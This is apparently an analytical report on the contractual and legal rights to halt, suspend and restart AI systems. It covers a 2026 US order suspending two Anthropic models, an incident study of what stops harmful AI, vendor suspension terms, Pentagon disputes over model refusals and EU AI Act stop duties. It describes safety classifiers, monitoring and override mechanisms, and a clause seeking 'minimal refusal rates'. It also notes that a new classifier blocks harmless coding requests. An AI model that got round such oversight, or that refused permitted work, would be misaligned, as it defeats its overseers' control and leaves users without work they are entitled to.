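The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies it as an "is-informed" letter, which the Commerce Department uses to tell a particular company that it needs a licence for a particular export. The order required a licence before any foreign person anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could access either model. The department gave the company 90 minutes, according to HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026). It didn't explain the security concern in detail in the letter, and officials had described the evidence only verbally, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

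This restriction was formally partial, since Americans could have kept using both models. But it took effect immediately, and Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so the company disabled both for all customers and left its other models running.

Access returned in stages. On 26 June, the government allowed Mythos 5 to return to a list of American organisations, more than 100 companies and federal agencies by Bove's count. The letter easing the order, quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*, also exempted the foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. Access now depended on a user's organisation instead of nationality, and a company can generally tell which organisation an account belongs to. The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next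 day, 19 days after the order.

No restart condition was published, so Anthropic's actions are the best guide to what the government required. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company worked closely with the government to train a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. Anthropic also found that every model it tried could produce the same exploit, which supported its earlier objection that other models had comparable abilities. If so, the new classifier fixed the reported defect without removing much danger. A restart test can therefore show that a repair works without showing that the original halt was necessary.

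The new classifier added in the repair blocks more harmless requests during routine coding, and McCann (2026), in *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos*, warned business customers not to expect a simple return to normal. A contract should therefore define what counts as a restored service. Otherwise, the vendor could meet the restart condition with a system that blocks so many harmless requests that the customer can no longer use it.

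When the models returned, Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to future models, dedicated research teams and a share of its computing power. It isn't publicly known whether any of this was a condition of lifting the order. A contract can avoid this uncertainty by letting the holder demand only what the restart condition lists, so that the holder can't keep a repaired system switched off to extract other concessions.

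The order's legal basis was uncertain too. Just Security judged the Export Controls Reform Act of 2018 to be the most likely basis. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) called the authority plausible but the facts unclear. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog disputed that giving users access to a model amounts to a "release" of controlled technology. S&P Global reported that Jeffrey Kessler, a Commerce official, told a congressional committee that other agencies had conducted no review and that none was required. The holder of a contractual right would have to identify the clause it relied on and the evidence for the breach. Its power would also be much narrower, since a contract normally lets a customer stop only its own use.

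The main practical lesson is that a holder can cut off one part of a service and keep the rest running only if the system already separates the two. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises companies to evaluate whether they need controls on users' nationality. Such controls would prepare them for a repeat of this order, but they require collecting identity documents from a great many people, and the next breach may call for a different dividing line. Most commercial contracts could rely on simpler divisions, such as accounts, organisations, tools and regions. If the freight company gives its agent a separate password for each system, it can block access to the payroll database and keep its lorries moving, whereas a single password for everything would force it to switch everything off.

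### What usually stops a harmful system

Perez's incident study found that nothing stopped most of the harmful systems, but it also shows what stopped the rest. He took the May 2026 version of the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms and near-harms involving AI, which held 1,480 incidents. He used 80 of them to develop his coding rules and had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently code the other 1,400. The models first screened out incidents in which AI was not central to the harm, which left 1,213. For these, they recorded what had stopped the system, if anything, and whether a stop would have been feasible. Perez resolved disagreements between the models by a procedure he had fixed before applying it to the whole set, and he decided the hard cases himself.

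| What happened | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Nothing stopped the system | 972 |
| A company or other private body decided to stop it | 76 |
| A government agency ordered a stop | 58 |
| A court ordered a stop | 41 |
| A platform or cloud provider cut it off | 34 |
| A technical cutoff inside the system worked in real time | 32 |

Technical cutoffs account for only 13% of the 241 stops. In the rest, somebody had to decide to stop the system, as Microsoft did in 2016 when it withdrew its chatbot Tay within a day because of its racist output. This supports the case for agreeing in advance who decides. But in 340 of the 972 unstopped incidents, a stop was available and nobody used it, so granting a right does not ensure that its holder will use it.

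In the other 632, a stop was possible, but the legal authority or the technology for it did not exist. Perez classed 506 of these as legal gaps. Contracts could fill only some of them, because many involve deepfakes or fraud, and a person whose face appears in a deepfake usually has no contract with the company whose model produced it.

In the cases where an agentic system could have had a stop but did not, the missing element was technical in 30 and legal in five. Of the 30 technical gaps, 15 involved vehicles, eight involved robots and only six involved software agents of the kind that books lorries. The evidence that agents mostly lack a technical means of being stopped is therefore strong for self-driving cars but weak for office software, where removing a password may be enough.

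Coding by language models adds its own uncertainty. Claude and Codex agreed on what had stopped the system in about 80% of incidents and on whether a stop was feasible in about 60%. Some of this agreement is due to chance, because most incidents belong to the single category "no stop". A standard correction is Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement that chance alone would produce. It equals 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Perez reports 0.46 for the stopping mechanism and 0.32 for feasibility. The first figure implies that chance would have produced agreement in about 63% of incidents. Perez notes that kappa tends to understate agreement when one category dominates, but the feasibility judgements remain shaky.

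Two models can also make the same mistake. Perez re-examined 24 incidents on which they had agreed and changed the coding of five. He deliberately chose difficult cases, so five in 24 isn't the error rate for the whole study. The split between legal and technical gaps is even less certain, because he has no measure of agreement for it and, under his rules, he counted harmful content spread through online platforms as a legal gap. A reader who thinks nobody can reliably filter such content would count many of those cases as technical gaps.

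The database probably understates how often people halt AI systems, since a system halted before it does any damage seldom makes the news. Because the database records failures, it can't show how often stopping works.

Perez surveyed forty laws, standards and company policies and found seven with binding stop requirements. Only three of these are aimed at a system in operation: the EU's AI Act, one of two Korean statutes, and Vietnam's 2025 law, which Perez thinks assigns responsibilities for stopping more completely than any other national law. The other four require suspending a service or ending a particular use. In California, for example, a provider must revoke a business customer's licence within 96 hours of learning that the customer has disabled the labels that identify AI-generated content. The safety frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI provide for delaying or withholding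 a model, but none provides for halting one already running.

None of the forty specifies who may authorise a return to service, or on what evidence. Parties who want a restart condition therefore have to write their own.

### Writing a restart condition

The vendor understands the system best but usually loses money while it is stopped, and the holder may have its own reasons to delay the restart. It is therefore better to name an outside tester in the contract, with a substitute in case the first is unavailable. The tester needs the breach logs, the exact version of the repaired system and permission to try to break it.

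A restart usually needs only one certifier. O'Brien and colleagues describe how vaccine trials resumed after a participant fell ill. An independent safety board investigated and recommended restarting, resuming slowly or staying stopped, and regulators then reviewed its recommendation. AstraZeneca needed approval from regulators in five countries to continue one of its trials. Each additional approval may catch an error, but it also lets one more body delay the restart by doing nothing.

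The tests should first recreate the original failure and then look for new faults, because a repair can introduce them. The pass mark also has to be attainable. Anthropic doubts that any developer can currently make a model's safeguards impossible to bypass, so a condition of "no known bypass" could keep a system off indefinitely. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, the company is drafting a scale that rates the severity of a bypass by how much ability it adds, how many kinds of attack it helps, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could find it. A contract could use such a scale to let a system resume despite minor weaknesses.

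A clean set of tests can miss a substantial breach rate. Suppose the freight company's agent completes 500 test bookings without opening a forbidden file. If its breach rate per booking were $p$, the chance of seeing no breach would be $(1-p)^{500}$, which falls below 5% once $p$ exceeds about 0.6%. The result therefore rules out rates above 0.6% with 95% confidence, but an agent that makes 1,000 bookings a week could still average up to six breaches in that time. Ruling out a rate above one in 10,000 with the same confidence would take about 30,000 clean bookings. Even then, the agent may behave differently in real use.

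This is a good reason to restart in stages. The agent could begin with a tenth of the bookings, with the payroll database still closed to it and a person checking the logs daily. Real work would then provide the evidence that the tests couldn't, while the remaining restrictions would limit the harm from another breach. But if the original breach could have caused a catastrophe, a staged restart would amount to experimenting on the public. O'Brien and colleagues want an extremely high bar for redeploying a model shown to be capable of catastrophic failure, and permanent retirement if no repair is good enough.

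A suspension with no end date can become a termination if nobody acts to lift it. Perez recommends that a government's emergency stop order expire after a short period unless the authority shows again that it is necessary. Perez also recommends that the order state the conditions for resumption and who may certify that they are met. The AI Kill Switch Act now before Congress meets only part of this standard. A company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours and get a decision within five days, but the order would have no expiry date or conditions for resumption.

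Time pressure can also lead a vendor to restart an unsafe system too soon, for example if it has promised its customers 99.9% availability. O'Brien and colleagues therefore suggest exempting safety halts from such promises.

If nobody decides whether the system may restart, a precautionary pause after an unproven alarm should lapse, but a halt after a proven breach should continue until the system passes its tests. Some proposals for computer chips go further and would let the hardware run only while a manufacturer or regulator keeps renewing its permission. This would stop a dangerous system even if its supervisor were absent, but a forgotten renewal would also shut down a harmless one.

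The freight company's contract might set out the steps after a proven breach as follows, with time limits chosen for illustration.

| Step | Who acts | Time limit | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver the logs and an explanation of the cause | Vendor | 2 days after the halt | The halt continues |
| Test the repaired agent | Named outside tester | 10 days after receiving the repair | The substitute tester takes over |
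| Accept the result, or object with written reasons | Freight company | 3 working days after a pass | Bookings resume at a tenth of normal volume, with the payroll database closed |
| Review the limited service and lift the remaining restrictions | Outside tester | 30 days after bookings resume | The restrictions stay, and either side may call in the substitute |
| Obtain a first pass | Vendor | 60 days after the halt | Either side may end the contract |

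## Rights held by the developer

The freight company can get a restart timetable like this only if its supplier is willing to negotiate. Most business customers accept a supplier's standard terms, which give the supplier the right to suspend service. Anthropic's commercial terms do this, as do OpenAI's *Services Agreement* (May 2025) and the *Customer Agreement* (2026) of AWS, Amazon's cloud business. The three sets of terms differ in what the supplier must believe before it acts, how much warning it gives and who bears the cost.

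### Suspension under standard terms

| | Anthropic | OpenAI, May 2025 | AWS, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounds | Risk to the service or an attack on it; misuse; a legal bar; a material rise in costs; a cutoff by Anthropic's own vendor | A legal requirement; breach of the agreement or policies; a "Security Emergency" | Security risk, possible harm to other customers, possible liability or fraud; material breach; unpaid bills; insolvency |
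| Proof | Mostly what it "reasonably believes or determines" | An actual breach, or a suspension "necessary" to deal with the emergency | What it can "reasonably determine" |
| Notice | Reasonable efforts, with no minimum period | Reasonable efforts to warn first, unless the case is too urgent | "Immediately upon notice" |
| Return of service | As soon as reasonably possible after the cause is cured | Prompt cooperation once OpenAI verifies the cure | No promise in the suspension clause |
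| Money | No liability for the customer's losses | Fees non-refundable; minimum commitments still due | Customer owes whatever AWS bills for the period; no service credits |
| Challenge | 45 days of talks, then arbitration | 60 days of talks, then arbitration | No appeal in the suspension clause |

OpenAI has since issued a newer edition, which took effect on 1 January 2026 according to ConductAtlas (2026), a website that tracks changes to companies' terms. The site's summary, *OpenAI Business Terms*, lists non-refundable fees, mandatory arbitration and a liability limit of twelve months' spending, all already in the May 2025 edition.

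None of the three suppliers has to prove a breach before suspending a customer, but the contract's wording affects who wins if the customer later objects. Anthropic and AWS can defend most suspensions by showing that their belief was reasonable. OpenAI's right to suspend for a policy breach applies when the customer "violates" its policies, with no allowance for a reasonable but mistaken belief. An arbitrator who finds no violation could also find that the suspension breached the contract.

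OpenAI has more discretion in an emergency. It defines a Security Emergency as use of the service that "could reasonably result" in a security risk, a credible risk of harm, an infringement of others' rights or legal liability. The freight company's agent opening the payroll database would probably qualify. But the definition covers use by a customer or its users, so it doesn't clearly cover a dangerous ability that OpenAI discovers in its own laboratory before any customer has used it.

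In that case, OpenAI would probably rely on its separate right to update the service. If an update materially reduces what the service can do, the customer has five business days after receiving notice to decide whether to leave, and must give 30 days' notice if it does. AWS promises 12 months' notice before it discontinues an important function, with exceptions for emergencies and legal requirements. A developer can therefore withdraw a model from all customers without alleging wrongdoing by any of them.

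The suspension clauses also allow suspension for reasons unrelated to safety. Anthropic may suspend a customer if serving it would materially increase the company's costs, and AWS may do so over an unpaid bill. None of the clauses requires the supplier to disclose its evidence, so a customer may not be able to tell whether it was suspended for safety or commercial reasons. By contrast, a party that terminates Anthropic's terms for material breach must give details of the breach.

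OpenAI accepts the tightest limits on the scope of a suspension. It must make reasonable efforts to keep an emergency suspension narrow, and if one user is the problem, it can ask the customer to suspend that user's account before doing so itself. For the freight company, this could mean that one dispatcher loses access for an afternoon while the rest of the booking service keeps running.

### Contesting a suspension

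Arbitration is slow compared with a suspension. If a halt costs the freight company \$2,000 a day, as in the earlier example, it would lose \$90,000 during the 45 days of talks that Anthropic's terms require before arbitration. Those terms let either side seek a court order in the meantime. OpenAI's narrower exception allows court orders only to stop unauthorised use or abuse of the service, or infringement of intellectual property, which mainly protects OpenAI, so a customer that wants its access back appears to have to wait for an arbitrator.

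A customer who wins a dispute may not recover much money either. Anthropic excludes liability for losses caused by a "Service Suspension", which it defines by reference to the permitted grounds. A customer could argue that the exclusion doesn't cover a suspension made without any of those grounds, but the general limits on liability would still rule out lost profits. AWS disclaims liability for the unavailability of its services and requires customers to pay their bills in full, without deducting any claim they have against it. Customers who prepay can lose more, because OpenAI's *Service Credit Terms* allow the company to suspend or terminate a customer's credit balance along with its access.

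A customer may also lose evidence it needs to defend itself. If the customer hasn't fixed the cause of a suspension within 30 days, AWS may terminate the account immediately. AWS normally leaves a customer's data in place for 30 days after termination, but it doesn't promise to do so when it terminates for cause. A freight company that keeps its only copy of the agent's logs on AWS could therefore lose its best evidence when AWS closes the account.

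The supplier has good reason to act first, because a company under attack can't wait 45 days and a compromised account may endanger thousands of other customers. But the need for speed has little bearing on whether the supplier should keep the money after a mistaken suspension or refuse to give its reasons the next day. A large customer could use OpenAI's order form, the document that sets out what a customer is buying, to negotiate a right to written reasons, a refund and a restart condition. The order form takes precedence over the standard terms, and most later updates do not apply to one that both sides have signed.

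### Terms for a government buyer

A buyer with strong bargaining power can limit the developer's rights. A version of OpenAI's agreement that the US government's procurement agency approved on 30 April 2026 removes breach of OpenAI's policies as a ground for suspending the service. This version applies to federal customers generally and is separate from OpenAI's defence contract. OpenAI may still suspend the service if the law requires it or if it must prevent or end a Security Emergency, but only for as long as reasonably necessary. If OpenAI discontinues a service, it must refund the unused part of the government's fees.

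The commercial edition let OpenAI terminate if a customer failed to cure a material breach within 30 days. In its largest change, the federal edition replaces that right with the government's disputes procedure. OpenAI must "proceed diligently with performance" until a dispute is finally resolved, and must comply with the decisions of the government's contracting officer. If an agency's use of the model violates OpenAI's policies without creating an emergency, OpenAI can complain but apparently has to keep the service running in the meantime.

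OpenAI's power to suspend in an emergency could conflict with its duty to continue performing during a dispute. OpenAI could argue that a suspension under the agreement is part of performing it. The agency could reply that the parties are disputing whether there was an emergency, so OpenAI must continue until that is decided. The agreement doesn't directly settle this. A developer that wants to keep its power to suspend should have the contract state that an emergency suspension remains in force during a dispute.

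### Anthropic's limits and the Pentagon

Pentagon contracts are a harder case for a developer's right to halt or restrict its system, because the Pentagon can claim that national security depends on the service and has powers that no private buyer has. On 14 July 2025, its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, worth up to \$200 million each, to develop agents for national security work (CDAO, 2025).

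More than 400 pages of paperwork on these deals became public after The Intercept, a news organisation, sued under the Freedom of Information Act. According to *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026), the heavily redacted papers commit the companies to building prototypes for uses ranging from logistics to warfighting. All four agreements include a provision for sharing data in both directions, which may help a developer notice that something has gone wrong.

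In *A Tale of Three Contracts*, the commentator thezvi (2026) describes Anthropic's arrangement more fully, though he had not seen the contract's wording, relied partly on private sources and openly sympathised with the company. By his account, the contract prohibited mass surveillance within the United States and autonomous weapons with no human in the chain of decisions leading to a strike. Anthropic also built a model for the arrangement, Claude Gov, which could refuse requests. Separate classifiers could block requests or flag them for later analysis, and Anthropic engineers working with the Pentagon could monitor what users asked. He did not know whether the contract guaranteed this access or the Pentagon merely allowed it.

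These prohibitions limit use from the first day, not only after a breach. Nothing in his account suggests that Anthropic ever halted a military operation. He reports that the company had not objected to any actual use and that nobody had complained of a wrongful refusal. The dispute was over what Anthropic would have the right to refuse in future.

In early 2026, the Pentagon asked to replace the limits with permission for "all lawful use". According to thezvi, both sides cared about this phrase because they believed it would also restrict the technical safeguards. If the contract permitted every lawful use, Anthropic might breach it by building a filter that refused a lawful request. He doesn't vouch for this reading. If it is correct, a developer could lose the right to use its own filters.

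The two sides also disagreed about the words "as appropriate", which qualified the Pentagon's offer to keep the ability to override or disable the AI system. Anthropic's lawyers thought the phrase would let the department decide that an override was not appropriate and go without one. The department might have a good reason to do so, such as the danger that an enemy would seize the override. A clause could allow for this by requiring some means of stopping the system at all times but letting the department choose which. thezvi thinks the parties had probably found acceptable wording on autonomous weapons, and that the last serious obstacle was the analysis of large amounts of commercial and public data about Americans.

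The talks failed. *Secretary of War Pete Hegseth Calls Claude a Security Risk*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that a week-long standoff ended with a White House ban on doing business with Anthropic. The Pentagon also labelled the company a supply-chain risk, a designation meant for suppliers whose products might endanger defence systems. The article adds that Anthropic vowed to sue, arguing that the government was restricting its business without proper reason or authority.

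That claim concerns the punishment, so a ruling for Anthropic could remove the designation without obliging the Pentagon to buy its models or accept its limits in the next contract. The developer's right to refuse certain uses therefore depends on its willingness to lose the customer, and here the Pentagon tried to make the loss much larger than one contract. Anthropic could have estimated the cost of ending a \$200 million agreement when it signed, but the cost of a label that might lead other contractors to avoid the company is much harder to estimate.

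### OpenAI's defence agreement

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon hours after the standoff ended. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later called the hasty deal a mistake that had made the company look "opportunistic and sloppy", and the parties renegotiated some of the restrictions. *OpenAI Ultraman* (GMT8 Press, 2026) reports that on 2 March Altman announced new clauses against the intentional surveillance of Americans, including through personal data bought commercially. The word "intentional" weakens the protection because motive can rarely be proved from a log.

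OpenAI says the agreement also has practical protections: the models run only in the cloud, OpenAI controls the safety stack (the model's refusals, the classifiers and the monitoring), staff with security clearances oversee the work, and the company could terminate the contract. Some of these are legal rights, but others work because OpenAI operates the system.

| Protection | What it rests on | What could defeat it |
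|---|---|---|
| Cloud-only deployment | Operation: the model stays on servers instead of equipment in the field | A host or customer that controls the servers and refuses to stop them |
| Control of the safety stack | Operation: a filter can block a request without anyone going to court | A contract term that makes the block a breach |
| Cleared staff | Operation: OpenAI employees can see problems and respond | The government withdraws their clearances or access |
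| Limits on surveillance | Law: the government promises not to use the models in certain ways | Secret evidence, or a dispute over intent |
| Termination | Law: OpenAI may end the relationship | A duty to continue during a dispute, or fear of retaliation |

A classifier can block a forbidden request in a second, while terminating the contract may take months and would also end permitted uses. But if OpenAI has agreed to provide a service, the Pentagon could treat an unauthorised block as a failure to perform.

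Cloud deployment also gives OpenAI less control on a classified network than on its ordinary service. Classified networks are isolated from the public internet, so engineers at OpenAI's headquarters may be unable to reach the model. OpenAI then depends on cleared staff inside the network. The contract may guarantee their access, but if it doesn't, the government can take away much of OpenAI's practical control by denying them clearances.

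*The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) describes an updated contract, numbered P00003, that The Intercept obtained. The contract bears directly on the safety stack because it contains a clause seeking a model with "minimal refusal rates". A separate document that both sides signed on 6 February 2026 indicates that OpenAI agreed that day to an expanded version of P00003.

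OpenAI and the Pentagon deny that the clause was ever in force. OpenAI says that the document was an early draft, that it rejected the wording, and that the final agreement omits it. But The Intercept had asked only for final, executed contracts, and none of the papers it received is marked as a draft. A government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed version, then hours later told the reporters to disregard this while the department investigated. The signed paper therefore proves that OpenAI agreed to a version of P00003, but not that this version contained the disputed clause.

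The clause would be a poor measure of performance even if both sides had accepted it. If military users send 10,000 requests, a model that correctly refuses 100 forbidden ones has the same 1% refusal rate as a model that wrongly refuses 100 harmless ones. A developer under pressure to lower the rate could fix the wrongful refusals, but it would be easier to stop refusing forbidden requests. A better clause would count only refusals that a reviewer later judges mistaken, and would exclude the prohibited uses altogether.

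The documents establish that the Pentagon at least proposed a term that would have put pressure on OpenAI's safeguards, which is a narrower conclusion than either side's public statements. The final contract may also contain the protections OpenAI describes, but a company's description doesn't show how a clause is qualified, what happens during a dispute or which document prevails when two conflict. In the April 2026 federal agreement, those details removed most of the termination right that OpenAI has against commercial customers.

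### Public functions and supplier limits

The Pentagon's case is strongest where it already depends on one supplier. thezvi reports that Claude was the only large language model in use on classified networks when the dispute broke out. If a developer can switch off a system that soldiers rely on, a private company that doesn't answer to voters can veto public decisions. It might use that power to enforce its own politics or to extract a higher price (the hold-up problem). Even a sincere safety halt could lead to deaths if it came halfway through an evacuation.

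The developer's case is that a lawful use can still be unsafe if the model is too unreliable for it. The developer usually knows more about the model's failures than the buyer does. Similarly, an aircraft manufacturer does not choose an air force's missions, but it can state the speed above which the wings may fail. This comparison supports Anthropic's limit on autonomous weapons better than its limit on surveillance, because the objection to mass surveillance would be no weaker if the model analysed personal data very accurately. The surveillance limit is a judgement about what the company is willing to help with. Suppliers often make such judgements, but superior technical knowledge gives them no special authority to do so.

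thezvi argues that restrictions on use are ordinary in defence contracts and that "all lawful use" is the unusual demand. If so, the Pentagon's claim that it cannot accept a supplier's limits is weaker than it sounds. It still matters when a limit takes effect. A supplier that excludes a use from the outset leaves the government free to find another tool before anyone relies on the first. A supplier that permits the use and cuts it off during an operation creates a danger of its own.

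A contract could reflect this difference by letting the developer block prohibited uses from the start, reserving immediate halts for malfunctions and security breaches, and requiring a handover period for everything else. The government and Anthropic were closer on the handover than their public statements suggested. The government meant to phase out Anthropic's contract over no more than six months, and the company was willing to help with the transition. But the developer needs to keep its safeguards running during a handover. Otherwise, a customer could get six months of unrestricted use by ending the contract.

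The Pentagon has also reduced its dependence on any one supplier by signing agreements to use models from OpenAI, Google, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia and the start-up Reflection AI inside secure systems, according to a Wall Street Journal report repeated in Financial Radars' *After Rift With Anthropic, DOD Signs With 7 New AI Firms*. With several suppliers, one company's halt is much less likely to disable a public function, but the customer can also more easily replace a developer that insists on strict limits with a less strict one. A developer's right to stop its own model may then protect its conscience and reputation without preventing the use it objected to.

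### Cutting off a customer for other reasons

Developers also end access when nobody has alleged a safety breach. On 28 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it intended to end Cursor's access to its models after SpaceX bought Cursor, which makes a popular AI coding tool. SpaceX also owns the developer of Grok, a rival family of models. OpenAI proposed ending access on 12 November, which gave Cursor 76 days to move its users to other models.

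The change of owner prompted this cutoff. A rival's ownership might raise legitimate concerns, since OpenAI's standard agreement forbids customers from using its models' output to develop competing models. But a suspicion that a customer might break this rule is not evidence that it has. The eleven weeks' notice also fits a commercial separation better than an emergency, since a supplier that expected imminent serious harm would be unlikely to continue the service for that long.

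Under its May 2025 terms, OpenAI may terminate for an uncured material breach or the customer's insolvency, and either side may decline to renew a contract with at least 30 days' notice. The terms give OpenAI no general right to terminate at will and do not list a change of ownership as a ground for termination. They also let a customer transfer the agreement, on 30 days' notice, to a company that buys substantially all of its business. If a customer were acquired, OpenAI would therefore need to wait for the contract to expire or find another basis for ending it, though a customer as large as Cursor may well have negotiated its own terms. Anthropic and AWS, by contrast, may both end their standard agreements for any reason on 30 days' notice.

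A developer that can end a contract for commercial reasons has little need to invent a safety breach to drop a customer. The temptation is greater when commercial termination is slow or expensive and the safety clause allows immediate suspension. A customer can reduce this risk with a contract that requires the developer to identify the safety ground and the evidence within a day or two of suspending service, and that treats a suspension without such a ground as a commercial termination, with the full notice period and a refund.

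## Rights held by the deployer

A deployer can usually stop using an AI system without anyone's permission. The freight company could switch off its booking agent immediately and have its dispatchers book by telephone again. But the vendor might keep charging for the agent, withhold the logs that would explain the fault, and take months to fix it. The deployer needs contractual rights to prevent this, especially if it hopes to use the system again.

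### What stopping leaves unsettled

Payment is the most immediate problem. Many contracts commit the customer to a minimum spend, which may stay due while the system is off. Suppose that temporary dispatchers cost the freight company \$2,000 a day and that the vendor's fee is \$1,500 a day. A halt costs the company \$500 a day if the fee stops with the agent, but the full \$2,000 if a minimum commitment keeps the fee running. At the earlier 8.3% chance that an alarm is real, the avoidable harm must reach about \$24,000 to justify a one-day halt under the minimum commitment, four times the roughly \$6,000 needed if the fee stops. The commitment therefore gives the company a reason to tolerate more danger, even though its right to halt is the same.

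The vendor also has less reason to repair the system quickly if it still collects its fee during a safety suspension. A contract can address both problems by stopping the fee during the suspension and reducing the minimum commitment in proportion, so that a 30-day halt takes 30 days off the year's commitment.

The customer also needs the logs, so it can tell which bookings to check, and a duty on the vendor to correct the fault. Shelkey (2026), in *Negotiating AI Provisions in Commercial and Technology Contracts*, reports that sophisticated buyers now push for audit rights, accuracy thresholds and obligations to repair poor performance. Vendors resist some of these terms, but he sees negotiations slowly shifting where AI performs critical tasks.

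Updates are hard for a deployer to control when the vendor hosts the model, because the vendor can replace it overnight. A right to refuse an update or return to an earlier version is of little use unless the vendor must keep the old version running. The contract should therefore specify how long the vendor must do so and who fixes security holes in that version during that time.

Dependence on one supplier weakens all of these rights. If a replacement agent would take four months to install, the vendor knows the freight company is unlikely to leave over a two-week dispute. Shelkey says parties often neglect exit terms until the customer wants to change vendors. He recommends planning for access during the wind-down, the return of data, help with the transition, and extracting customised model components and settings. After a safety breach, the customer may want to read the old system's records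 without letting the agent act, so the contract should provide for read-only access.

### Duties under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act will require some deployers to stop using their systems. It divides the duties for high-risk systems between the deployer and the provider. The provider is broadly the company that develops or commissions a system and supplies it under its own name. In the freight company's case, the provider is probably the agent's vendor, even if another company trained the model.

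Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the provider to design a system that people can oversee and interrupt, through a "stop" button or a similar procedure that halts it in a safe state. The deployer must then assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, as the law firm Steptoe explains in *EU AI Act Decoded*. For example, the only nurse on duty should be able to press the stop button without first calling a manager.

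*Article 20* requires a provider with reason to consider that its system doesn't conform to the Act to immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate, and to inform deployers where applicable. If the system also presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, the provider must immediately investigate the causes, together with the deployer if the deployer reported the risk. The duty to correct depends on conformity with the Act, so a system could exceed the error rate allowed in a customer's contract without triggering it.

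Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires deployers to monitor high-risk systems. Under Article 26(5), if a deployer has reason to consider that using the system according to its instructions may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority (the national regulator) without undue delay, and suspend use. The deployer doesn't need proof that anyone has been harmed. Because suspension is a duty, the deployer can't waive it in exchange for a discount. The Act doesn't specify whether the fee continues during the suspension, so the contract needs to cover this.

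None of these duties applies yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force six days earlier and postponed them. *New application dates high risk AI system rules* (2026), from the leasing industry federation Leaseurope, lists the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those embedded in products. According to National Law Review, stand-alone systems include those used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, and embedded systems include those in products such as medical devices. An agent that only books lorries probably isn't high-risk, so the freight company would have to rely on its contract even after 2027.

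The Omnibus may also narrow some duties for AI in products. Its text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires the Commission to specify by August 2027 where product-safety law can replace parts of Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25, provided overall protection doesn't fall. Those articles include the provider's duties on the stop function and corrective action, but not the deployer's duty to suspend use.

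### Contractual powers and statutory roles

A contract can give the deployer powers that the Act doesn't, such as a right to return to an earlier version, and can make them take effect on signing. But the parties can't settle by contract which of them is the provider. The Society for Computers & Law's *EU AI Act Contractual Clauses*, a set of sample terms by practising lawyers, warns that the parties' agreement is unlikely to change a regulator's view. A deployer becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on the system, modifies it substantially or puts a system that wasn't high-risk to a high-risk use.

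National Law Review's *Contract Architecture* (2026) recommends "step-in rights", which let a customer take specified actions when a vendor keeps failing. If a customer used such a right to retrain a high-risk model, the change might count as a substantial modification and make the customer the provider, with a duty to correct later faults. It would be safer for the customer to use the right only to switch versions, bring in an outside tester or send the work elsewhere.

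If a customer does become the provider, the Omnibus will require the original provider to supply documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted access for testing. The duty does not apply if the original provider clearly specified that its system was not to be changed into a high-risk one.

The parties can still divide the costs. For example, a vendor might promise to reimburse the customer for losses from a suspension. However, the Society for Computers & Law cautions that one party may have trouble recovering a regulatory fine from the other.

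### Published model clauses

The most detailed public template for buyers is the European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025), which the Commission calls a working document and not an official position. The law firm Cooley points out in *Model contractual clauses for AI procurement in the EU* that private companies can use the clauses too. The Society for Computers & Law wrote its model clauses for contracts between two commercial parties under English law and based them on the AI Act as it stood in October 2024. Both sets are designed to fit inside a longer contract, so some of their gaps are deliberate.

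| Subject | European Commission, high-risk version | Society for Computers & Law |
|---|---|---|
| Suspension | The system needs a stop function; no right for the buyer to suspend the contract | Either side may suspend at once, by written notice, after the other's material breach of listed clauses |
| Payment during a halt | Silent | Silent, unless the parties list payment among the duties the customer may suspend |
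| Logs | Supplier keeps those it controls and hands them over at the end; live access is optional | The system must record events; delivery to the customer is only a suggestion |
| Audit | Once a year, or after a substantial modification | Silent |
| Correction | Immediate, once the supplier has reason to think the system fails the clauses | As Article 20 requires, with immediate notice to the customer |
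| Updates and rollback | New assessment after a substantial modification; no right to refuse it or roll back | Both sides must agree to changes that affect the system's legal status; no rollback |
| Termination | A missed repair deadline puts the supplier in default; no termination clause | After 30 days without a remedy, or at once if no remedy is possible |
| Exit with data | Handover on request, in a common file format, with possible exceptions for the supplier's data | Silent |

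The Commission's stop function is a design requirement that ensures the buyer's staff can halt the system. It doesn't suspend the buyer's contractual obligations, so the buyer may still owe the fee. The Society for Computers & Law provides a right to suspend the customer's "relevant obligations", with a blank for listing them. If the customer forgets to include "payment of fees", it may still have to pay while the system is halted.

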